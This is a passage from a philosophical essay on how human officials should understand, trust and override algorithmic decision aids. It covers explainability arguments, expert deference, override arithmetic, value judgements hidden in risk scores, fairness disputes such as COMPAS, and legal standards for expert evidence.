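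A real example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent Australians thousands of notices demanding repayment of benefits. It estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their earnings over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she was out of work and entitled to benefits. Lazar observes that an explanation of the system's decisions showed that it was applying a rule it should not have been applying. Any competent citizen could have understood the rule and objected to it.

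Lazar replies to London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation by saying that medicine is unusual. Doctors can test treatments in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar also thinks that people would have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. The comparison between a dictator and an opaque system is weaker when an elected legislature has openly chosen the system, published the test results and can withdraw it, because citizens then keep much of the control that a dictator would deny them.

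Lazar has in mind explanations of whole decision systems more than of single cases. Citizens should be able to learn what rules a system applies, what data its developers used, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. Where publishing these details would let people cheat, elected representatives can examine them in private. Citizens do not need a technical account of the model. If the agency can produce an explanation when someone properly asks for one, Lazar's argument does not show that each official must have the reasons for each output.

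### Robbins's catch

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that calls for explainable AI focus on the wrong thing. Whether people need to explain an action depends on what they did and whom it could harm, and the same should be true of machines. Robbins's daughter has to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. Similarly, no explanation is needed when a system flags a suspicious mole, because the result is only a biopsy and dermatologists also find it hard to say what malignant moles look like.

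For decisions that do need explaining, such as refusing a loan, Robbins presents a dilemma modelled on Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*. Suppose an opaque system rejects an applicant, with the explanation that he is short and lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. The explanation is useful only if the loan officer already knows that these grounds are unacceptable and that a low income relative to rent would be acceptable. But if the bank knows which considerations are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that banks should not use opaque systems to refuse loans.

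The dilemma does not account for the fact that someone can recognise a bad reason without being able to write down a complete set of good ones. A loan officer can see that height is irrelevant without knowing how much weight to give a missed payment from three years ago. The designers of the Colorado risk score chose which facts about a family to consider, but they still needed machine learning to work out the weights from old records. A person could read the resulting formula, though, so the example also supports Robbins's suspicion that opaque systems are often unnecessary.

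Robbins's argument is stronger when a system finds something new. If a medical system bases a diagnosis on the exact colour of a patient's eyes, the doctor can't tell whether this is a discovery or a mistake. Robbins says that researchers should test the connection and, if it is real, add it to the rules that doctors and simpler programs use. Herbert could do something similar on a small scale. If the system reports that people with April's qualifications soon leave, he can look up how long such people have stayed at his company. Robbins would call this a gain in knowledge rather than a moral safeguard, but it could also protect April.

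### Which kinds of understanding these arguments support

The argument from responsibility supports knowing the reasons for a particular output more strongly than it supports knowing any of the other four things a decider might understand. That support is strongest when the decider can weigh those reasons and no available track record settles the matter. In other cases, she may decide just as well if she knows how often the system is wrong about people like the one in front of her, or which facts it leaves out.

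To answer for a decision, the decider must be able to give reasons for it. They need the system's reasons only if the decision rests on its recommendation, as it does for the woman with breast cancer. An employee who judges an insurance claim without seeing the system's score can justify the result from what is in the file.

Authenticity and publicity both give people grounds to ask which value choices the designers made and what evidence there is that the system is reliable and fair. Authenticity requires the decider to know these things so that she can compare them with her own commitments, while publicity requires the agency to be able to explain them to the public, along with what the output means and what it is for. An official who knew all this but was forbidden to disclose it would not satisfy Lazar.

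None of the arguments requires the decider to know how the system works internally. Robbins gives agencies a reason to prefer a readable formula when one would do the job, but Herbert could study every weight in such a formula and still not realise that April's college is historically Black.

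## How much weight the advice should carry

A supervisor has read a family's file and sees no reason to send an investigator, but a system with a better record than hers recommends sending one. Even if she has good grounds for trusting the system, she still has her own reasons for closing the report. She could set them aside and adopt the system's answer, which philosophers call preemption, or weigh them together with that answer, which they call the total evidence view. Philosophers developed both views for human experts before anyone applied them to machines.

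### Setting one's own reasons aside

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, adapts Raz's account of authority from what people should do to what they should believe. Suppose someone conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski holds that the expert's belief should replace her own reasons for and against the answer, instead of being added to them as one more reason. A non-human system, such as satellite navigation, can also be an authority, although Zagzebski thinks that trust between people gives human authorities a stronger claim.

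Her main argument concerns track records and comes from Raz's example of buying and selling shares. If an investor always follows an adviser who is right more often than she is, she does as well as the adviser. If she treats the advice as just one consideration, her own reasons will sometimes outweigh it. In those cases she follows her own less reliable judgment, so over time her record will fall below the adviser's.

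The philosopher Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, objects that this argument works better for shares than for beliefs. An investor must either sell or not sell, but a believer can also suspend judgement, which is better than believing something false. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and the believer can follow her. Dormandy (2018), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?*, adds that if the expert is right 70 percent of the time and the layperson 60 percent, someone anxious to avoid error may do best to believe neither. Officials rarely have this option. A supervisor can make a phone call before deciding whether to send an investigator, but if she never decides, no investigator is sent.

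A more familiar worry is that experts sometimes say absurd things. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that someone who has set aside all her own reasons has none left for rejecting such advice. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, replies that people should set aside only their reasons within the expert's field. A patient needs no medical knowledge to work out that she cannot swallow more than one pill a second. Grundmann adds that some absurd-sounding claims are true. If someone lengthened a rope around the equator by 12 metres, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round (12 ÷ 2π). Most people expect the gap to be close to zero, and they would be wrong to trust that intuition over a mathematician.

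Lackey also describes an American gynaecologist who used his medical authority to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor assures a patient that a procedure is standard, preemption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that preemption applies to what an expert believes, and that a patient with reason to think he is lying has not learned what he believes. Hexsel is right, but the patient's suspicion may rest on her own idea of what a medical examination involves, which is the kind of reason preemption excludes.

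### Keeping them in the balance

Lackey concludes that people should treat an expert's answer as weighty evidence and add it to everything else they know. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects that preemption gives especially odd results when the expert and the layperson already agree. In Dormandy's example, a botanist on an Alpine walk identifies some flowers as Bavarian gentians. Suppose a hiker already believed this from her own reading. Preemption requires her to stop relying on the reading and believe it on the botanist's word alone. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, her belief has lost its only support, even though the reading was sound.

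Having several reasons for a belief makes it more stable. Dormandy compares this to two polls before the Brexit referendum. In one, 50 of 100 voters plan to vote "remain" and 40 "leave", so ten more "leave" voters would produce a tie. In the other, the figures are 50,000 and 40,000 out of 100,000, and ten more would make almost no difference. Both polls put "remain" at 50 percent, but the second result is much harder to change.

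Keren objected that if the botanist has read the same books, the hiker counts them twice. This is a good reason for the hiker not to become more confident, at least if the botanist has given a probability that already takes the books into account, but the hiker can still keep the books as evidence to fall back on.

Dormandy largely agrees with Zagzebski about what a person should believe when their own reasons go against the expert's answer. If a tie looks green, that is normally a reason to think it is green, but not for someone who knows the lighting is green. Dormandy argues that an objection similarly loses all its force once a real authority has considered and rejected it. It keeps some force against a lesser superior, as when a doctoral student disagrees with a professor.

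Hexsel argues that a layperson should give her own reasons within the field no weight. If she gives them any, her confidence will differ from the expert's, which she has reason to think more accurate. The argument works if the expert has already taken her reasons into account, but it fails if she has evidence the expert has not considered, because combining their judgements can then be more accurate than relying on the expert's alone.

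Suppose an official is right 70 percent of the time and her system 90 percent, as with Herbert and his system, and their errors are independent. In 100 yes-or-no cases they disagree in 34, and the system is right in 27 of those (79 percent), as before. They agree in the other 66 and are right in 63 of them (about 95 percent). An official who ignored her own judgement and was always 90 percent confident in the system's answer would trust it too little when they agreed and too much when they disagreed.

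The system's answer is still probably right in both groups. She should therefore accept it under both preemption and the total evidence view, which differ only over how sure of it she should be. That difference can matter in practice because disagreement raises the chance that the system is wrong from about 5 percent to 21 percent, which may justify a call to the child's school before she acts.

### Lange's exceptions

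Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total evidence view to AI. Lange thinks that some systems may be reliable enough to count as authorities, but that preemption is riskier with them than with people. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know, as the Douglas County caseworkers assumed about criminal records. Lange therefore proposes that a decider should withhold or reconsider her deference in four circumstances:

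1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

This concedes most of preemption. If none of the exceptions applies, the decider's own reasons make no difference to her answer, however strong they seem to her. Defenders of preemption also accept versions of the exceptions. Grundmann confines preemption to the expert's field, and Hexsel's version does not cover evidence that the layperson has reason to think the expert ignored. A system with known recurring errors would hardly count as an authority. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a decider does with her own reasons while she defers. Lange wants her to keep those reasons in mind,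 so that she notices when an exception applies and does not lose her skills. But a supervisor who defers in nearly every case may not get enough practice to maintain those skills.

How often a decision-maker defers under Lange's rule will depend on the system. If a program and a radiologist examine the same scan, the fourth exception will rarely apply, and the rule will amount to preemption. The Colorado score, by contrast, does not use the current allegation, so every report contains something the system did not consider, and a supervisor could invoke the exception for every report. Lange's rule specifies when she may stop deferring, but not whether her answer is then more likely to be right than the system's.

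### When an override improves the result

In the example, the official is right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements, or 21 percent. If she overrode the system whenever she disagreed with it, accuracy would fall from 90 percent to her own 70 percent.

Each correct override gains one case and each mistaken one loses one, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. Ten overrides in 100 cases, six of them correct, would raise accuracy to 92 percent. Ten that she picked at random from the disagreements would include about two correct ones, and accuracy would fall to 84 percent. (This counts all errors as equally bad, although a needless visit and a missed case of abuse are not.)

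When she and the system disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 in favour of the system. To override it rationally, she needs evidence that favours her answer by more than 27 to 7, or nearly four to one. The evidence has to be new, because her 70 percent record already reflects what she usually knows. Suppose she calls the school, and what the teacher says is five times as likely if her answer is right as if the system's is. The odds become 35 to 27 in her favour, and she should override the system. If it is only three times as likely, the odds are still 27 to 21 in the system's favour, and she should not.

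Lackey suggests that a layperson could follow an expert except when she is sure that the expert is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople are often sure and mistaken, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. Suppose the official feels sure in 60 percent of the disagreements in which she is right, and in 30 percent of those in which she is wrong. Her certainty is then evidence that she is right, since she is twice as likely to feel sure when she is right as when she is wrong. But this evidence is too weak to justify overriding the system whenever she feels sure, because only about a third of her overrides would be correct (4.2 out of 12.3) and accuracy would fall to about 86 percent.

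Her power to override the system improves accuracy only if she can tell when she is right and the system is wrong. Accuracy would rise to 97 percent if she could always tell, but if she can't tell at all, she will get the most answers right by never overriding it. There may be other reasons to leave the decision with her.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that knowing how confident the person and the system each are is not enough to settle how much weight the advice should carry. They assume that both are calibrated, so when either gives a 70 percent chance of yes, the answer is yes 70 percent of the time. They consider fixed rules for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident side. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same side, it will in some situations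 be less accurate than both the person and the system.

The theorem's one exception is that it is safe to follow a calibrated person or system that is completely certain. Merely feeling sure does not make an official calibrated in this sense. Under this exception, one side could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. The theorem also does not imply that combining judgements usually fails. Peng and colleagues conclude that guaranteed success requires something more, such as independent errors or data on how the two sets of judgements relate to each other and to the truth.

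### Shared errors and missing facts

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often wrong. A model trained on caseworkers' past decisions may overlook the same children that caseworkers do. The table keeps the official at 70 percent and the system at 90 percent, and varies only how many cases they both get wrong.

| Both wrong, per 100 cases | Disagreements | Official right in | Evidence she needs to override | Accuracy with perfect overrides |
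|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 (25%) | more than 3 to 1 | 100% |
| 3 (independent errors) | 34 | 7 (21%) | more than 27 to 7 | 97% |
| 6 | 28 | 4 (14%) | more than 6 to 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | no amount is enough | 90% |

Even in the first row, the official is right in only a quarter of the disagreements, so with these records disagreement alone never justifies an override. As the errors overlap more, she can correct fewer of the system's mistakes. In the last row, she makes all of the system's mistakes and 20 more of her own.

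Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who knows that an AI's forecasts have some connection with the truth, but not how accurate they are. If the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, or tend in the opposite direction, she can be sure of improving her own estimate by adding a small multiple of the part of the AI's forecast that she could not have predicted from her own. If the errors tend in the same direction, this works only if the AI is good enough, and her own judgement poor enough, to compensate. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of large language models and found that the errors did tend in the same direction. Prompting the models to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

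Taking advice can leave a decision-maker worse off if they overlook that they and their adviser relied on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a system each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients. After one alarm, the chance of disease is only 6.5 percent. After two independent alarms it is 83.1 percent, which may be enough to justify treatment. But if both alarms come from the same misleading shadow on an X-ray, the second adds nothing, and a doctor who thinks it does may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

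Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. An ideal reasoner allows for the overlap and is never worse off for seeing the advice. When someone ignores a moderate overlap, advice from a weak system does harm, but advice from a sufficiently accurate one helps. When she ignores a high overlap, it is always best for either her or the system to decide alone.

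The official is in a better position when she has facts the system lacks. Suppose that 8 of the 34 disagreements depend on such a fact, for example what a teacher saw that morning, and that she is right in 6 of those. In the other 26, she and the system have the same facts, and she is right once. If she overrides the system only in the first group, accuracy rises from 90 to 94 percent. Like Herbert with his phone call, she needs to know only what the system leaves out. The reasons for a particular output could also help her, by showing that the system had the relevant fact but weighed it wrongly.

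When a person and an AI system disagree, much of the possible gain from combining them is lost without a way to tell which is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people and AI models on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. Only the people's answer was right on 12.7 percent of the questions, and only Sonnet's was right on 15.5 percent. Someone who always knew which to follow would have been right 78 percent of the time.

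Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules, most of them based on confidence, for choosing between the two answers. Even the best rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better source alone. They also found less overlap between the people's errors and a model's than between the errors of two different models. An agency that wants a second opinion on a system's answer may therefore learn more from a person than from another system.

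An agency could look for better rules by recording who turned out to be right in past disagreements and which facts were involved. In child protection, though, it may never learn what happened in the families nobody visited.

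## Value judgements inside technical advice

A missed case of abuse is a worse mistake than a needless visit, and somebody has to decide how much worse. On the traditional view this is the decision-maker's job, because experts supply the facts and the means while people with authority choose the ends. If the work divided that neatly, an official could treat a risk score as plain fact and make every value judgement herself.

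### Weber's amateur

The German sociologist Max Weber gave this division its best-known form. *Communication on the Science-Policy Interface* (Sokolovska, Fecher and Wagner, 2019) describes his view that scientists can make policy more rational but should stay out of the ethical judgements behind it, because such judgements are subjective. On this view, an epidemiologist can tell a minister how many deaths each vaccination plan would prevent, but not whom to protect first.

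In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, Weber writes that a political master facing trained officials is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, a parliament or a people with the power to hold referendums. Officials widen the gap by keeping what they know secret, often only to protect their own power. Weber doesn't conclude that officials therefore rule. He points out that a group can be indispensable and still have no power, like the slaves in slave economies.

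A minister can choose only among the options she is given. If her officials bring her two vaccination plans and leave out a third, they have made part of her choice, and she may never find out.

### Habermas's three models

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in 2026, thought the division was wrong even when officials are honest. In a 1963 essay, which Sager (2007) summarises in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, Habermas described three ways in which politics and science can work together:

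- In the decisionistic model, politicians with little scientific knowledge set the goals, and a professional administration carries them out.
- In the technocratic model, a specialised and scientifically informed administration dominates the politicians.
- In the pragmatistic model, the two sides look for solutions together, and neither ranks above the other.

Weber's minister belongs to the decisionistic model. Habermas objected that it treats people's values as brute facts, which a leader can only choose between or add up. Technocrats go further and take goals such as growth or security as given. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, Habermas worried that nobody then discusses what kind of growth or security people want, or why. In *Can There Be an Emancipatory Rationality?*, Nielsen explains that Habermas thought both models mistakenly limit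 reason to finding the best means, so that basic ends become like tastes, which people have but cannot assess.

Suppose a county decides to visit every family in which a child has at least a 10 percent chance of coming to harm. Its analysts then report that this would mean visiting 60 percent of the families reported to it, but it has staff to visit only 30 percent. The county might hire more people, accept more risk, or offer some families help instead of an investigation. It did not fully know what it wanted until it saw what its goal would require. Weber could accept that experts should report such requirements, but Habermas wanted a back-and-forth discussion that included the public.

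Sager tested the models with a survey of alcohol prevention policy in the Swiss cantons. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policies, and cantons where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more. Cantons with a dominant administration and close ties to scientists did best overall, an arrangement closer to technocracy than Habermas would have liked. But a canton can have a broad policy and deliver a lot of it even if its citizens have never discussed the goals.

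### How sure is sure enough?

Habermas was concerned with how experts and politicians talk to each other. The American philosopher Richard Rudner found value judgements in the scientific work itself. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, sets aside the familiar point that scientists' values influence which topics they study, since a critic can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science. His own argument is this:

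1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make ethical judgements.

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Rudner compared two hypotheses: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An inspector who is 98 percent sure of each might sensibly ship the buckles but hold back the drug. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had explicitly asked themselves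 this.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied the first premise. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. For example, a batch of vaccine might be given to children or to animals. These uses require different levels of certainty, and the scientist may not know which one the buyer has in mind.

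Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 98 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98 percent, and so has made a value judgement. This does not follow, because someone can be 98 percent sure of something without accepting any further claim about how sure to be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of Steele's case concerns the form in which advisers must report their results.

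In Colorado, the workers talked about the score from 1 to 20 rather than the percentage behind it, so whoever set the boundaries between the twenty bands influenced which differences in risk the workers would notice.

### A family at 15 percent

Once an official has a probability, Jeffrey's division of labour is useful. Let p be the probability that a child will come to harm unless the agency investigates. Let N be the cost of a needless investigation and M the cost of a missed case. Closing the report has an expected cost of p × M, and investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N. Investigating is worthwhile when the first is larger than the second, which is true when

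p > N / (N + M)

If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.10. If it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.20.

For a family with a probability of 0.15, investigating has an expected loss of 0.85 whether a missed case counts as a loss of 9 or 4. At 9, closing the report has an expected loss of 1.35 (0.15 × 9), so the agency should investigate. At 4, the expected loss of closing it is 0.60, so the agency should close the report. Two supervisors could agree on the facts and the probability and still reasonably make opposite decisions because they weigh a missed case differently.

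By the same formula, anyone who investigates only above a threshold t is treating a missed case as (1 − t) ÷ t times as bad as a needless visit. A threshold of 14 percent implies that a missed case is about six times as bad, and a threshold of 48 percent implies that it is barely worse, which few people in child protection would say they believed. Any threshold an agency uses implies some ratio, so the agency is making this judgement even if it declines to discuss it.

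The calculation assumes that an investigation always prevents the harm. If it did so only half the time, a missed case would count as 4.5 on average instead of 9, the threshold would rise to about 0.18, and the agency would not investigate the family at 0.15. The Colorado percentages are also chances of removal to foster care, not of harm. To use them in the formula, someone has to decide how well removal stands in for harm.

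### Choices made before there is a probability

Jeffrey's reply assumes that scientists can arrive at the probability itself without making value judgements. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s separated how scientists come up with ideas from how they justify them, and held that only reason and evidence should count in justification. She rejects this ideal, and argued in a 2000 paper that inductive risk also arises earlier, when scientists choose their methods and describe their data.

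Her main example was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times and came to different conclusions about how many showed tumours. Some slides were borderline. Counting these as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as harmless may leave people exposed. The pathologist chooses which of these errors to risk before anyone calculates the probability that a given dose causes cancer.

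The people who build a risk score face similar borderline cases. Of 1,000 children with similar histories, for example, an agency might have formally removed 140, while another 40 went to live with a grandmother because a caseworker suggested it, without a court order. If the designers count only formal removals, the model will give such children a 14 percent chance of removal. If they also count the informal moves, the figure will be 18 percent. An agency that treats a missed case as five times as bad as a needless visit should visit when the chance is above about 17 percent (1 ÷ 6), so it would visit these children only if the designers had counted the informal moves.

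In defence of Jeffrey's view, the philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by hedging their conclusions. The designers of the Colorado tool could report a chance of "14 to 18 percent, depending on what counts as a removal", and leave the definition to the official. That works well for one choice, but ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 possible versions of a model, and no supervisor has time to compare 1,024 scores. Someone has to select the few choices worth reporting, which takes a judgement about which differences matter. The designers could have reported more than they did, but they would still have had to make that judgement.

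In Douglas's view, scientists' values may help determine how much evidence is enough, but they may not replace evidence or decide what is true. A designer may count the informal moves because missing a child in danger is so serious, but she may not delete a thousand records because the scores they produce would embarrass the agency.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The choice of what a system predicts can matter more than any borderline record. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. The program predicted each patient's treatment costs for the coming year. Sick people usually cost more to treat, and insurers have good records of costs, so cost seemed a sensible measure of need.

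However, the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Although the program did not use race as an input, Black patients were therefore sicker, on average, than white patients with the same score. Among patients in the top 3 percent, whom the program automatically identified for extra care, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients in that group from about 18 percent to 47 percent.

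The score also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. A doctor who took the score as a measure of illness would have been relying on a judgement she had never made, that the people who most need help are those the health system spends the most on. An insurer trying to save money might defend that judgement, but few doctors would if it were stated explicitly.

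This sort of problem is older than machine learning. *Policy analysis, science and politics* (Hoppe, 1999) recalls that critics of techniques such as cost-benefit analysis objected that these brought in politically biased assumptions "in the guise of 'technicalities'". Hoppe adds that policy experiments can help people choose the better of two causal explanations, but are little help in choosing how to define the problem. For example, a hospital could use a trial to find out which of two programs predicts costs better, but not to decide whether it should predict costs at all.

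### Two measures of fairness

Even with an agreed target, designers have to decide how to distribute mistakes between groups. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, the program at issue in the Wisconsin case of Loomis, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

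Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. Of the defendants the program rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants reoffended. Both sides had their figures right but disagreed about which figures a fair program should make equal.

In that year and the next, researchers proved that a program usually can't satisfy both sides. Let r be the proportion of a group who reoffend, v the proportion of flagged people who reoffend, and s the proportion of reoffenders whom the program flags. The rate of false alarms among people who do not reoffend is then

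[r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

Suppose that half of one group and a fifth of another reoffend. Suppose also that, in each group, 60 percent of the people the program flags reoffend, and the program flags 60 percent of those who reoffend. Among people who would not have reoffended, it then flags 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. The designers could lower the first group's rate to 10 percent without changing the share of flagged people who reoffend, but the program would then miss 85 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40 percent of the other's. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no false alarms, at least one of these three measures has to differ between them.

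Northpointe's measure suits a judge, who sees a high score and wants to know what it implies about the defendant. ProPublica's suits a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble and wants to know how likely the program was to rate him as dangerous. There are serious arguments for each measure, but statistics cannot settle which matters more. Both sets of figures also depend on arrests being a fair guide to crime, since the records show only whom the police arrested.

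### What an uninformed official gives up

Suppose the supervisor's screen shows only the word "low" for the family at 15 percent, because the designers set the threshold at 20 percent. She believes that missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless visit, so by her own standards she should investigate. If she closes the report because the risk is labelled low, she thinks she is acting on a fact, but she is acting on the designers' judgement about how much risk to accept, which was a large part of what she had to decide.

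This differs from ordinary delegation because the supervisor doesn't know there is a decision she could take back. A patient who asks her surgeon to choose between two operations knows there is a choice, and could still make it herself.

She still makes the final decision, since she can investigate a family whatever the screen shows. But unless she knows where the line is, she can't tell whether to be more or less cautious than the designers were. If they had already set it at 10 percent because they feared missing a case, and she also investigated families just below it to be safe, she would be adding her caution to theirs and would visit more families than either she or they thought right.

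A more serious objection is that all advisers make such choices. An immunologist decides which side effects are worth recording, and the minister who relies on him doesn't know about most of those decisions. If every hidden value judgement took part of the decision away from the minister, no minister would ever have fully decided anything. The conclusion should therefore cover only choices where a reasonable alternative would have led to different advice. Many of an adviser's choices make no such difference, and a minister can ignore those without giving up any part of the decision.

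To learn which value judgements matter, she can ask the immunologist what he would have advised if he had counted milder side effects, and he can probably tell her. The supervisor can't question a score, but her agency could rerun the model with a different definition of removal and count how many families crossed the threshold. That would give a more exact answer than most human advisers could. So hidden values are no worse in an algorithm than in a person if the agency is willing to test for them and allowed to publish what it finds.

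### Settling the choices in advance

Perhaps individual supervisors shouldn't make these choices. If one supervisor treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless visit and a colleague treats it as four times as bad, whether a family with a 15 percent risk gets an investigator depends on who is on duty. An agency that sets one ratio for everyone treats families more equally. Weber thought that modern officials work under general rules for a similar reason, since people who demand equality before the law don't want officials to do business "from case to case". On this view, a supervisor who applies the agency's threshold gives up no authority, because setting the threshold was never her decision.

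This is a good reply, and it greatly reduces what each official needs to know, but it requires that someone with the authority to choose actually did so. The hospitals that bought the cost-predicting program could have decided, after discussion, to give extra care to the most expensive patients. If they instead assumed that the vendor's score measured need, they had adopted that policy without knowing it, and their doctors were following it although nobody responsible for the patients had chosen it.

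The reply also depends on other people being able to find out what the agency chose. Weber held that every act of bureaucratic administration has, in principle, "rationally debatable" reasons behind it. Citizens have no reasons to debate if the agency keeps its threshold secret, or if it copied the threshold from a neighbouring county without asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes Habermas's fear that elites would turn questions about the good life into technical problems for experts, so that public discussion of values would seem unnecessary. A county risks this when it lets the people who configure the software choose the ratio.

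An agency also can't settle everything beforehand. It may have set its ratio by assuming that a needless visit gives a family little more than an unpleasant afternoon. But a supervisor may know that the mother in a particular case fled an abusive official in another country and would be terrified by an investigator at the door. If the supervisor knows what the agency assumed, she can see that it doesn't hold here and ask for an exception. She can't tell whether an exception is justified or just her personal preference if she has only been told to act on scores of 18 and above.

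Rudner thought scientists would eventually need a science of ethics to make value decisions openly and well, and he expected that to take many generations. A county needs much less. It could write down that it considers one missed case as bad as nine needless visits, that it uses removal to foster care as its sign of harm, and that it has chosen to make a score mean the same thing for every group of families, even though false alarms will then be more common in some groups. A parent with no training in statistics could read that and object to any part of it.

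## What law asks of people who decide on expert advice

Even after a county writes down the value judgements behind its risk score, its supervisors still have to know how much they must understand before they act on a score of 15. Legislatures and courts have answered similar questions for judges, company directors and doctors, and the European Union has begun to answer them for people who oversee algorithms. The answers differ even within one profession. An American trial judge must examine an expert's methods before a jury hears the expert's opinion, yet a Wisconsin judge may consult a risk score whose method is secret when sentencing a defendant.

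### Judges as amateur scientists

At James Frye's murder trial, the judge refused to let an expert testify about a lie-detector test that used Frye's blood pressure. The jury convicted Frye, and in 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the judge's refusal. It held that a scientific technique must be generally accepted in its field before a court admits expert testimony based on it. A judge who applies this rule doesn't have to understand the science, only to find out whether the relevant scientists accept it. The result depends heavily on which scientists the judge counts as relevant. Forensic dentists long accepted that they could identify an attacker from a bite mark, but scientists outside the field later found little evidence that they could.

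The Supreme Court replaced the Frye test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), though New York and some other states still use it. The case concerned two children with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none of the studies found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the earlier studies. The lower courts rejected this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods behind it.

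The Supreme Court sent the case back and told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. It suggested they ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique goes wrong, and what standards govern its use. General acceptance became one consideration among several.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that Frye no longer applied but dissented from these instructions. He accepted that judges have some duty to screen experts, but not that they must "become amateur scientists" to do it. He wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some other judges would not know either. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues confirmed his suspicion in 2001, when they reported that only about one in twenty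 of the 400 state trial judges they had surveyed clearly understood falsifiability or error rates.

But when the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges decided it without much science. Judge Alex Kozinski admitted that they were "no match" for the witnesses. The court noticed that the families' experts had not studied Bendectin before the lawsuits and had published none of their work on it. A layperson can check both facts, and both fall under Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts.

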